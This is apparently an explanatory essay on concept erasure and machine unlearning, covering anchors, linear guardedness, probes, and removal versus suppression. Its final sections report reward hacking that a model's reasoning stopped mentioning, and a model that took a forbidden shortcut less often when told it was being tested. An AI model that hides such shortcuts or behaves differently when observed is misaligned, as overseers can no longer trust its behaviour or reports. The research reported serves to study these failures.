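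The SELECT method starts from a list of siblings that a language model suggests. It favours siblings with weak links to the words that usually surround the target, because a prompt with "red", "wound" and "stain" may still produce blood-like marks after "blood" has been erased. It then picks the one that reads most naturally in the original prompts and protects several of the others from the edit. On the nine objects, a classifier recognised the erased target in 0.5 per cent of images with SELECT, 45.9 per cent with the empty prompt and 35.6 per cent with the fixed anchor "ground". Neighbours scored 91 to 93 per cent under all three. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor, because SELECT protected named neighbours while the fixed anchors came with a random list of protected concepts. "Ground" also isn't an obvious general category for a target such as a cat.

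Bui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues agree that a synonym is too close and an unrelated concept too far, but they disagree about the concepts in between. The Clumber spaniel looks so much like the English springer that it might well count as "visually similar" in the SELECT experiment, where visually similar anchors did worse than siblings. The two types are hard to separate even within SELECT, since the dachshund is a visually similar anchor for the corgi in the ten-concept experiment but the sibling that SELECT chooses for the corgi in the nine-object test.

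### Cars in place of celebrities

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) also compared anchors in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* and found much smaller differences. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of erased concepts that a classifier no longer recognises and the percentage of other concepts that it still recognises.

| Task | Anchor | Erased, still recognised (%) | Others, still recognised (%) | Overall score |
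|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five object classes | empty prompt | 7.4 | 97.9 | 95.2 |
| | random | 6.2 | 98.3 | 96.0 |
| | chosen for similarity | 4.6 | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| 100 celebrities | empty prompt | 4.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| | "cat" | 4.2 | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| | "car" | 4.5 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| | "person" | 3.9 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| | "celebrity" | 3.4 | 94.4 | 95.5 |

Closeness of meaning can't explain why "car" does almost as well as "celebrity" and better than "cat". The scores understate one difference, which is that for the five objects, the chosen anchors cut the share of images in which the erased concept survived by more than a third, from 7.4 to 4.6 per cent. Still, none of these results resembles the damage that Bui and colleagues found with a badly chosen target.

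Differences between the methods probably explain much of this. Concept Ablation and AGE train the model to match its output for the erased concept to its output for the anchor. Sun and colleagues rotate a set of weights that process the prompt, and use the anchor only to decide which directions the erased concepts should avoid. They acknowledge that the resulting pictures may fall between concepts instead of matching the anchor. The anchor is less likely to do harm when the model doesn't have to copy it.

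Their edit also protects other concepts more heavily. One term preserves the model's response to the words in a large collection of ordinary image captions. Without it, the score for 100 celebrities fell from 95.5 to 93.8, about the same drop as when the empty prompt replaced "celebrity". The test measures retention on portraits of the same 100 celebrities that the edit explicitly protects. The object test uses ten everyday classes such as cats, deer and trucks, so an edit that turned one kind of spaniel into another wouldn't affect the score.

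Celebrities may also be unusually easy to erase. Zhang and colleagues moved parts of an erased model into the original model, one at a time, to see which parts were responsible for the erasure. The most influential of 16 parts accounted for 72 per cent of the effect on average for celebrities, compared with 26 per cent for objects. Erasing celebrities also depended less on the choice of anchor. Across seven types of anchor, the target was not weakened enough in 3 per cent of cases for celebrities, 11 per cent for objects and 35 per cent for artistic styles. The choice of anchor therefore seems to matter most when the method copies the anchor's output and unprotected neighbours are tested closely.

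Even the broader category can work if the method uses it differently. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader category as the anchor for every object. During generation, the method subtracts the model's prediction for the erased concept from its prediction for the anchor. This largely cancels out what "English springer" and "dog" have in common and leaves a direction that leads away from the breed. The method corrects the image only when generation heads towards the erased concept. On 12 kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 3.3 per cent of images and other objects in 86.3 per cent.

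In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) also put only a loose constraint on where the erased concept ends up. They push it away from its old position and require only that it keep a set share of its original similarity to a general anchor. In their illustration, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 to "professional" and "street performer" has 0.4. If each must keep 80 per cent, the minimums are 0.72 and 0.32. A single minimum for both would be too strict for "street performer" or too lenient for "nurse".

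### What the substitute commits the model to

These experiments rank anchors by how well they suppress the erased concept and how little they damage everything else. They support using nearby concepts as training targets, at least for methods that copy the anchor. But none of them includes a model trained without the erased concept, so they don't show that a model trained without images of the breed would draw a Clumber spaniel when prompted for an English springer.

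A substitute can also mislead the user. Someone who asks for an English springer and gets a Clumber without warning learns something false about the breed, which is close to the dishonesty that Gu and colleagues object to in text. The problem is worse with people. SELECT redirected 100 celebrities to other real celebrities, using the actor Lupita Nyong'o as the anchor more than a dozen times. If someone asked for a picture of an erased actor under arrest, the model might show a recognisable person who had nothing to do with the request. The gain over using "a person" as the anchor depended on the editing method, and it seems a poor reason to show somebody else's face. With one method, the share of portraits in which a detector still recognised the erased celebrity fell from 24.2 to 12.7 per cent. With another, it fell only from 2.5 to 1.6 per cent, and the score that combines erasure with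 preservation got slightly worse.

The nearest concept also depends on who or what chooses it. Chatthee and colleagues call the choice of replacement "inherently subjective" because "Barack Obama" could become "Person", "African American" or "U.S. president". Each replacement keeps a different part of what the model knew, so they leave the decision to the user. Bui and colleagues took their neighbours from a classifier's guesses and Zhang and colleagues took theirs from a language model, and the results with ChatGPT's list show how much such a choice can affect the outcome. When a developer wants to erase a whole family of concepts, the best substitute for one may also be a target. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with large sets of celebrities and artists, and stopped protecting each target's siblings in those cases.

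Some concepts have no obvious sibling. For nudity and sexual content, SELECT's anchors are "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and "a gardener planting flowers in a public park". These anchors suppress nudity well. With one editing method, a detector found 15 exposed body parts in images from a set of risky prompts, compared with 75 when the anchor was "a person wearing clothes" and 647 for the original model. However, images for ordinary prompts moved further from the reference images than they did with the plainer anchor. Nothing about nudity makes a gardener a nearer alternative than a welder or a dentist. Chatthee and colleagues tested whether their method spared similar celebrities and artists, but they had no standard set of comparable concepts for running the same test on nudity.

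Sometimes the closest picture without a thing has nothing in its place. SELECT's experiment lists Big Ben and the Taj Mahal among the siblings of the Eiffel Tower. Either is a reasonable substitute in a close-up of the landmark, but in a view across Paris, filling the gap with rooftops would change the picture much less than adding the Taj Mahal. The siblings of "knife" include the spoon and the hammer. A spoon is a reasonable substitute on a dinner table, but it would make a picture of a man threatening someone absurd. A hammer would preserve the threat, though an empty hand may be closer to the original than either. An anchor chosen in advance for the word "knife" can't depend on the rest of the picture.

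## Information that can no longer be recovered

Some researchers consider a concept absent when nobody who examines the model's activations can recover it. They judge absence by the model's internal state because its outputs can be misleading. A text-to-image model that draws a hammer whenever the prompt asks for a knife may still contain the information needed to draw a knife. Similarly, a model can learn to refuse a question while still giving the true answer a high probability.

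The case for requiring that information be unrecoverable is strongest when outsiders can inspect the model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, point out that developers increasingly publish model weights, and that auditors who check whether a company has deleted data may have the same access. They also prove that a model's outputs alone can't show whether the information is gone. The last step of a typical classifier multiplies the final activations h by a matrix W. Suppose Wz = 0 for some nonzero vector z, and an unlearned model has the same activations as a retrained one, except that z is added for every forgotten image. Because W(h + z) = Wh, the two models give identical answers for every image, but anyone who can read the activations can identify the forgotten images by looking for z.

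This standard, like that of a neutral output, doesn't require choosing a replacement. It needs only examples with and without the concept, and a test of whether they can be told apart from the activations.

### Guardedness

Let X be a representation, such as the activations at one layer, and let Z be the label that says whether the concept is present. Choose a class 𝒱 of predictors that try to work out Z from X, and a loss L that measures their errors. X *guards* Z against 𝒱 if the best predictor in the class does no better than the best constant guess b:

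$$\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[L(f(X),Z)\big]=\min_{b}\,\mathbb E\big[L(b,Z)\big]$$

If 20 per cent of inputs carry the concept, the best single guess for every input is a probability of 0.2. A predictor cannot improve on this guess by using a guarded representation.

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, proves that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if its average is the same for every value of the concept. Linearly guarded means that no linear predictor, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, can predict the concept from the representation better than by guessing. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear predictor's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average representation, so groups with the same average representation also have the same average score. The usual losses are convex,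 so the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that average score. The predictor would therefore do at least as well by giving every input the average score, which amounts to guessing.

Their eraser makes the averages equal with a single formula:

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, rescales the result so that all directions vary equally and independently, and uses the projection P to pick out the part that varies with the concept. It then undoes the rescaling (the + marks a pseudoinverse, which allows for directions with no variation) and subtracts that part from x. For a concept that is either present or absent, every representation moves parallel to the line joining the two groups'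 averages. How far it moves depends on all its activations, so the eraser can use correlations between them to change the representation less.

"Least change" means that, among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that achieve linear guardedness, this one has the smallest average squared distance between the old and new representations. This remains true even if the distance measure weights some directions more than others.

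### Guarded against whom

The guarantee doesn't rule out every way of recovering the concept. Suppose inputs without the concept have the value 0, while those with it have the value 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor trained to output probabilities learns nothing. But the rule "anything below −0.5 has the concept" identifies three quarters of the inputs that have it, with no false positives, and a predictor that squares the value separates the groups perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased representations with small neural networks, and notes that the guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser and may not carry over to new data. The later layers of a network are nonlinear too, so the network itself may be able to use information that a linear probe can't detect.

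Removing linear information about a concept can make the concept easier to recover by nonlinear means. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* describes a variant for cases in which each input's true label is known, which allows a smaller edit, but warns that this edit can increase the information available to nonlinear predictors. Suppose two equally common groups have the values 0, 1 and 2 and the values 1 and 2, with all values equally likely within each group. Their averages are 1 and 1.5. Moving both averages to 1.25 changes the first group's values to 0.25, 1.25 and 2.25, and the second's to 0.75 and 1.75. The groups no longer share the values 1 and 2, so a nonlinear predictor can identify the group from any value.

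### What the eraser puts in the concept's place

Even a perfect guarantee of erasure does not determine what the erased representation should look like. Suppose an activation is 5 for the 20 per cent of inputs that carry a concept and 0 for the rest. Setting it to any single value for all inputs erases the concept completely, so neither linear nor nonlinear predictors can recover it.

| Every input moves to | Average squared change | What the result resembles |
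|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | an input without the concept |
| 1 (the average) | 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4 | no input that ever occurred |
| 5 | 0.8 × 25 = 20 | an input with the concept |

All three values satisfy the definition, including the one that makes every photograph look like a photograph of a wolf. The LEACE formula gives 1, the average, because that changes the activations least. Only 0 matches what the model computes when the concept is missing, but it requires a larger change. The gap between the average and zero shrinks for rare concepts. If 1 per cent of inputs carried the concept, the average would be only 0.05. Researchers who overwrite activations to study how a network works also have to choose between the average and zero.

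The reference therefore comes from the second criterion, least change, and would differ under another criterion. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) separates the two steps, first requiring zero covariance between representation and concept, then choosing the eraser that meets this condition with the least distortion. An alternative called SPLINCE meets the same condition but also preserves the covariance between the representation and a label that the user still needs. If a company wants to remove gender from a representation of CVs but keep profession, and the two are correlated, SPLINCE and LEACE will produce different representations, although both count as erasing gender.

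### Probing unlearned and retrained models

Most unlearning methods have no such guarantee, so researchers test them with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Gao and colleagues removed classes from image classifiers, then trained a linear probe on the last layer of activations using all the original labels, including the forgotten class. The table gives the percentage of forgotten-class images labelled correctly after they removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

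| Model | Its own answers | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained images | 0.0 | 67.1 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 |

(SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on retained images and to disagree on forgotten ones.)

The random-label model had lost almost no information internally. Gao and colleagues traced this to the final layer, where each class has a weight vector that normally points towards that class's average activations. Unlearning turned the forgotten class's vector away from its activations but left the activations clustered as before. When the researchers applied random labels to the final layer only, so that the activations couldn't change, the classifier still got every forgotten image wrong and labelled 93.4 per cent of the retained ones correctly,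 slightly better than with random labels applied to the whole network.

The last row is harder to reconcile with the internal-state view, because a probe could identify the class 77.4 per cent of the time from the activations of a network that had never seen it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to features that transfer from other classes. Their other results fit that explanation. On all three image collections, the retrained model's probe accuracy was lower when they removed more classes, presumably because fewer related images remained to learn from. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it fell from 85.2 per cent with one class removed to 60.9 per cent with ten. The 85.2 per cent is higher than the original model's 75.0 per cent, although one class is a small sample.

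A developer who wants no recoverable information has a different target from one who wants to match retraining. Gao and colleagues lean towards the first target and look for methods that leave less information than retraining does. They tie each class's final-layer weights to its average activations, so that unlearning can't work only by moving those weights away from the activations. With one unlearning method, this cut probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2 per cent, while the model's accuracy on retained classes was 91.8 per cent. That probe accuracy was 46 percentage points below the retrained model's, which is too low if the target is to match retraining. With random-label unlearning, the same constraint left the model classifying 80.7 per cent of the "forgotten" images correctly, so the constraint sometimes prevented forgetting.

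### Comparing whole representations

A probe asks one question of the activations. Yong and colleagues compared their overall structure, and they trained ten retrained models, so that they could tell a failure to forget from the ordinary variation between training runs. They removed one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

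X and Y hold two networks' activations for the same images, one image per row. XXᵀ is then a table of how similar the first network's activations are for each pair of images, and CKA measures how similar this table is to the second network's. CKA equals 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

For forgotten images, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84. None of the seven unlearning methods reached that range. The table shows four of these methods, all of which gave almost no correct answers on the forgotten class. In the last column, a round is one pass through the training images.

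| Model | Similarity to retrained models | Linear probe (%) | Rounds to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 98.2 | – |
| Another retrained model | 0.80 | 45.1 | 44–48 |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46.0 | 4–5 |
| Random labels | 0.09 | 74.7 | not reached |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70.2 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70.2 | 15–16 |

SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for forgotten images than for the rest, and POUR-D works directly on the representations. Two of the methods left the model further from the retrained models than it was before unlearning. The methods also tended to shift the activations of retained images in the wrong direction. SCRUB shifted the average activations of forgotten images in nearly the same direction as retraining did (a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 is identical), but for retained images the similarity was −0.28, compared with 0.54 for another retrained model.

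However, low similarity to the retrained model doesn't prove that knowledge remains. A linear probe recovered no more from the SCRUB model than from the retrained one, yet SCRUB's CKA score was only 0.52. Stretching the activations in one direction would change CKA without adding or removing any information. CKA measures how closely a model matches the retrained reference, while a linear probe tests whether the class can be recovered linearly. Yong and colleagues call their finding an inconsistency with retraining, and they don't treat a score inside the range as proof of forgetting.

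The probe figures also depend heavily on the set-up. The retrained model scores 45.1 per cent in Yong and colleagues' experiment and 77.4 per cent in Gao and colleagues', although both used the same image collection and type of network. Yong and colleagues started from a network already trained on CIFAR-100 and trained their probe for only ten rounds. A probe accuracy of 70 per cent would suggest retained knowledge in the first experiment and over-forgetting in the second, so it means little without a retrained model from the same experiment.

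*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) found the same pattern at a larger scale, after removing 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Every unlearned model was more similar internally to the original than to the retrained model. One of the best methods relabelled each forgotten image with the remaining class that the original model ranked highest. This cut accuracy on the forgotten classes to 1 per cent, but on images of household and office objects the resulting model's CKA with the retrained model was 0.916, hardly above the original's 0.898. The original and retrained models were already 88 per cent similar on ImageNet, probably because related classes remained. Kim, Cha and Kim therefore recommend removing all the classes that resemble those in the test images, which makes the original and retrained models differ more and the test more demanding.

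### Small changes to the input

Representations are one place to look for what a model still knows. Another is the neighbourhood of the forgotten images. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, removed half the images of one CIFAR-10 class, made 100 slightly noisy copies of each forgotten image, and compared how often the unlearned model m and a retrained model a labelled them correctly:

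$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

Here x′ is a copy of image x that differs by at most τ, and y is the correct label. If the retrained model gets 60 copies right and the unlearned model gets 75, the ratio is 1.25. Hsu and colleagues call a ratio above 1 *residual knowledge*, and found it in more than 7 per cent of forgotten images at a noise level of about 0.03. Gradient ascent and SSD had average ratios below 1 even without noise. Both had forgotten too much. Gradient ascent misclassified 61 per cent of the forgotten images and SSD misclassified 66 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the retrained model.

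The ratio is a sensible comparison, but the 7 per cent is hard to interpret because Hsu and colleagues compare the retrained model with itself, which gives exactly 1, and not with a second retrained model. Two retrained models would also disagree about some noisy copies. Comparing ten retrained models, as in Yong and colleagues' study, would show how often.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement near forgotten images is inevitable in high dimensions, even for methods that meet the (ε, δ) standard with ε and δ above zero. The proof assumes that images lie on a sphere with thousands of dimensions and that the two models already disagree on at least half of it. It then uses the fact that almost every point on such a sphere lies close to any region that covers half the surface. Hsu and colleagues consider the assumption about disagreement easy to satisfy with more than two classes,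 but half the sphere is a lot of disagreement for models that are supposed to be nearly indistinguishable.

### Relearning speed

If unlearning has only suppressed information in a model, a little further training on the forgotten material should restore it. Researchers measure this by counting how many rounds of training the model needs to regain a set level of performance. A low count alone doesn't show that the information remained, because a network trained on dogs and foxes will learn to recognize wolves quickly even if its training included no wolves. It is evidence of remaining information only if the unlearned model learns faster than a model retrained without the forgotten material, when both are given the same examples.

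In Hsu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the retrained model needed 17 rounds of training on average to learn the forgotten images. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained images matched the retrained model's accuracy almost as closely as the best method did, but the resulting model needed only one round. Plain gradient ascent also needed one, although its accuracy on the forgotten images had fallen far below the retrained model's. A model can therefore perform worse than a retrained one on the forgotten images and still have kept most of what it needs to recognise them.

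An unlearned model can also relearn a class too slowly. Models unlearned with SCRUB, or with the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, had not recovered the class after 30 rounds of relearning. A model that never learned the class should learn it at the normal speed, so unusual resistance is another way an unlearned model can differ from the retrained reference. A developer who fears that someone will retrain the model may still prefer this resistance.

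Yong and colleagues gave each model only five images of the forgotten class and measured how long it took to label 90 per cent of new ones correctly. SSD and POUR-D reached that level sooner than any retrained model, with accuracy on retained classes between 77 and 83 per cent. SCRUB was the fastest, but its accuracy on retained classes fell to zero. The random-label model never recovered within the limit, even though a probe could identify the forgotten class from its activations 74.7 per cent of the time. Three of the ten retrained models didn't recover either, so the measure is noisy and a single retrained model is a weak comparison.

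Gao and colleagues reject relearning time as a measure because performance on forgotten data is easy to restore. If the activations still separate the forgotten class from the others, adjusting the final layer is enough, and this is partly true even of models retrained without that data. This is a good reason to distrust absolute relearning speeds, but it matters less when an unlearned model is compared with several retrained ones, because they have the same advantage.

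### How much information should remain

One response to the limits of linear guardedness is to guard against every possible predictor. The representation would then have to be statistically independent of the concept, with the same distribution whether or not the concept is present. This removes far more than the concept itself. For example, if most wolf photographs show snow, the representation must also lose much of its information about snow, because that information would help a predictor guess "wolf".

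Images pose a deeper difficulty because a photograph of a wolf contains the information that distinguishes it from a photograph of a dog, whether or not the network has learned to use it. A powerful enough probe trained on labelled wolves could learn to recognise them from any activations that preserve the picture, even those of a network with random weights. Part of a probe's success therefore comes from its own training. To leave no recoverable information, the network would have to discard details that a network trained without wolves would keep. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, the original and retrained models had similarities of about 0.9 at the three earlier layers examined, so most of the processing there hardly depended on whether the network had seen the class.

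The strict standard fits facts in a language model better. The question "What is the effective date of the contract?" doesn't contain the date, so if a probe that wasn't trained on that contract can read the date from the activations, the information must have come from the model. Even then, the right threshold for absence may be probe accuracy above chance, since a model that has never read about a novelist can often infer a likely birthplace from the name.

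A model retrained without the data would show how much can be learned without it. But for a concept such as "violence", researchers can't train such a model until someone specifies which data to leave out, as Yong and colleagues acknowledge. Until then, researchers can use a probe to measure how much information remains in a model, but they have no baseline to compare it with.

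## The view that the purpose decides

In one of Hsu and colleagues' experiments, a classifier unlearned with SCRUB still hadn't recovered the forgotten class after 30 rounds of relearning. A model that never saw the class should learn it at the normal speed, so SCRUB went wrong if the aim was to match a retrained model. But it did better than retraining if the aim was to stop anyone from restoring the class. Some researchers conclude that the choice of reference should depend on why someone wants the removal.

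*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SCRUB, makes this argument by setting different goals for different reasons to delete. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a wolf labelled "dog". If the developer deletes it because such labels reflect a bias, the model should never give that label again, and any other label is acceptable, even "truck". If the developer deletes it as a labelling mistake, the model should stop confusing wolves with dogs. If the photographer asks for its deletion for privacy, the model should give the old label as often as a model retrained without the photograph would, because an unusually high error on it could reveal the deletion.

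SCRUB alone maximizes error on the forget set, which suits removing bias. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues add a step called rewinding. They save a copy of the model after every round, measure the final model's error on held-out images of the same kind as the forgotten ones, and return to the copy whose forget-set error is closest to that figure. For example, if the held-out error is 12 per cent and the forget-set error after three successive rounds was 3, 11 and 40 per cent, they keep the second copy. The held-out error stands in for a retrained model's error, and it will be too high if unlearning has also damaged performance on held-out images.

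Kurmanji and colleagues also cite two arguments against defining success as a match with retraining. Thudi and colleagues (2022) showed that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost identical weights, so matching a retrained model's weights doesn't prove that a model has forgotten. Goel and colleagues (2022) argued that a match isn't necessary either, because retraining with slightly different settings can produce different models.

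### Removal and suppression

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's weights. Suppression keeps unwanted content out of the outputs by changing the model or putting a filter around it. Bogen and colleagues think suppression has more in common with alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, than with unlearning.

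Either goal, removing information from the model or suppressing it in outputs, can succeed while the other fails. A filter can block a phone number that is still in the weights, and a model retrained without the number can still generate it because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Neither removal nor suppression controls what people do with harmless-looking outputs, and both can affect material that nobody meant to change. Bogen and colleagues therefore want researchers to test each method against the rules of a specific area of law or policy instead of making general claims.

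In *SoK*, a review of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by the same distinction. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and refusal training and RMU as attempts at suppression. They suggest that data protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. However, their formal definition requires every method to bring the model's outputs as close as possible to a retrained model's. Refusal training doesn't fit this definition, because it is designed to produce replies that differ from a retrained model's.

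A method's goal may also differ from what it achieves. Ren and colleagues conclude that methods meant to remove knowledge mostly suppress it. In one study they describe, unlearning moved a model's activations for forgotten TOFU authors far from those for retained authors, while activations for authors it was never trained on stayed close to the retained ones. The activations evidently still distinguished the authors the model was supposed to have forgotten. When researchers put a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question, the model got worse at answering the ordinary one too.

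### Personal data

A person who asks a company to delete personal data may object only that the company used it without consent. Retraining without the data resolves that complaint. Bogen and colleagues add that it may not matter if the model can still infer something about the person from data that other people agreed to share. In that case, the retrained model is the right reference.

If the person wants to stop strangers from finding something out, retraining may not be enough. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who gives a retrained model someone's address and a few demographic details, then asks about that person's health. The model may infer the answer from what it learned about similar people, and preventing this requires suppression. Bogen and colleagues compare suppression to a 2019 ruling by the European Union's highest court, which required Google to keep certain links out of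 searches for a person's name within the EU but didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

"Privacy" is therefore too broad a purpose to determine the reference. The request must also specify which data count, since a person's photographs might include family pictures, or a stranger's holiday snap with that person in the background.

### A copyrighted work

Copyright protects the wording of a novel but not the ideas or facts in it. A model may therefore use what it learned from the novel, provided that its outputs don't come too close to the text. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn this into a definition called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work C, they choose a *safe model* that had no access to C, such as one retrained without it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C and every prompt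 x,

$$\Delta\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\text{safe}_C(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le k$$

Δ measures in bits how far the outputs of p diverge from those of the safe model. In the strictest version, it is the largest value of log₂(p/safe) over all the outputs that p can produce. It follows that

$$p(V_C\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(V_C\mid x)$$

where V_C is the event that the output is substantially similar to C. Suppose the safe model would produce such a text by accident once in a billion attempts. With k = 10, p can do so at most about once in a million, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

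The safe model sets a limit on copying, and p doesn't have to imitate it closely. The definition also doesn't restrict the weights. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model whose weights encoded the entire training set might not infringe copyright if it never produced anything similar to the protected works. That model would fail the standard that information must be unrecoverable.

However, a ten-bit limit would be far too loose to protect privacy. If the safe model gives a person a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a rare disease, ten bits are enough for p to output the diagnosis with certainty. Vyas and colleagues note that a leak of a few bits can seriously violate someone's privacy but is unlikely to amount to copying a work.

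The purpose doesn't fully determine this reference either, because someone still has to choose k and the safe model. One construction by Vyas and colleagues splits the training data in two, with each work in only one part, and trains a model on each part. At least one of the two models is then safe for any given work, and a third model can combine them. But the split fails if copies of a work end up in both parts. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

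*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable word-for-word copying. The definition limits the output for each prompt separately, so ten bits from each of 100 prompts can add up to 1,000. It also gives no guarantee when a single prompt uses the work's unprotected ideas, because the safe model may then be fairly likely to produce something similar.

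### Hazardous knowledge

A developer who removes knowledge about weapons wants to prevent the model from helping someone build one. Retraining without a list of dangerous papers may not achieve this. Bogen and colleagues observe that formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry, and that removing all high-school chemistry would be excessive. A user can also paste an excluded paper into the prompt and ask the model to explain it.

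The danger depends partly on what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues cite a version of OpenAI's safety framework that rated a model as high-risk if it gave meaningfully better help that enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat. This suggests comparing what a person can do with the model to what the same person could do without it, for example with a search engine. By that standard, a model may keep facts that any textbook explains, but it may have to refuse requests that a retrained model could answer.

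The standard for absence also depends on who has the weights. If users can reach the model only through a company's service, refusals and filters may be enough. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the filter or train the model further, so the standard should be how hard it is to recover the knowledge.

Even a hosted model needs adversarial testing. Ren and colleagues cite an attack that, without access to the weights, recovered 54 per cent of the forgotten knowledge by adding specially optimised text to the prompts. They also warn that some attacks are too powerful to be informative, because an attacker who can directly adjust the numerical representation of the input can make a model output facts it never learned.

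### Flattery and other behaviours

Flattery is a harder case because there is no fact or document to delete. Suppose a developer wants to stop a chat model from praising users' writing more than it deserves. Users will still submit stories, and the model will still respond in some way. Even a refusal is a response, and it is useless to someone who asked for feedback. The absence of a behaviour is therefore a different behaviour, which someone has to specify.

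Suppose the flattering model rates stories from 1 to 10, and gives an 8 to a story that deserves a 4 and a 10 to one that deserves a 9.

| Possible meaning of "no flattery" | Weak story | Good story |
|---|---|---|
| The rating furthest from the old one | 1 | 1 |
| No praise, so nothing above 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The old rating minus the average excess | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| The rating the model gives if the user says a stranger wrote the story | 4 | 9 |

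The top row applies Kurmanji and colleagues' goal for biased labels. For a classifier, any label other than the biased one may be acceptable, but feedback that is as far as possible from flattery is contemptuous. Banning praise is as unfair to the good story as flattery is to a writer who needs criticism. Subtracting the average excess, here 2.5 points, from each score leaves the weak story overrated and makes the good one underrated.

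The last row looks best only because the example assumes that the model rates strangers' work accurately. A model that overrates everybody's stories would also pass this test. The test also rules out adjustments that many people would want, such as gentler feedback for a nine-year-old. The developer could instead use experienced editors' ratings as the reference, but editors disagree, so the developer would have to decide whose judgement to follow.

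A developer who retrains a model still has to choose what should replace the unwanted behaviour. If flattery came from training on users' ratings, the developer could retrain without the ratings that rewarded it. That would show how much those ratings contributed, but the new model would still learn some way of responding to stories from the remaining data. If those data contain many polite reviews of bad stories, the new model may flatter too.

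### When a behaviour only seems to be absent

Developers also need a way to tell whether the unwanted behaviour has stopped. Google had this problem with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (the text it produces while working towards an answer) as well.

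Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall.

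If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse, because the model could hack without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

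Looking at a model's actions is better, but a model may act differently when it can tell it is being tested. In an experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 per cent). The post describes the work as very tentative, but a drop that large shows how a behaviour could seem absent in a test and return in ordinary use.

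### Who decides, and what if purposes conflict?

One objection is that this view only moves the dispute from the reference to the purpose. The person who requests a deletion, the company that runs the model and the regulator may describe the purpose differently, and the company has an incentive to choose one that its method already serves. If the company may choose after seeing the results, it can count almost any method as a success. For example, it can call a model that refuses to answer "suppressed" and say that one that hallucinates "behaves like a retrained model". Developers can limit this by stating the purpose and the reference before testing.

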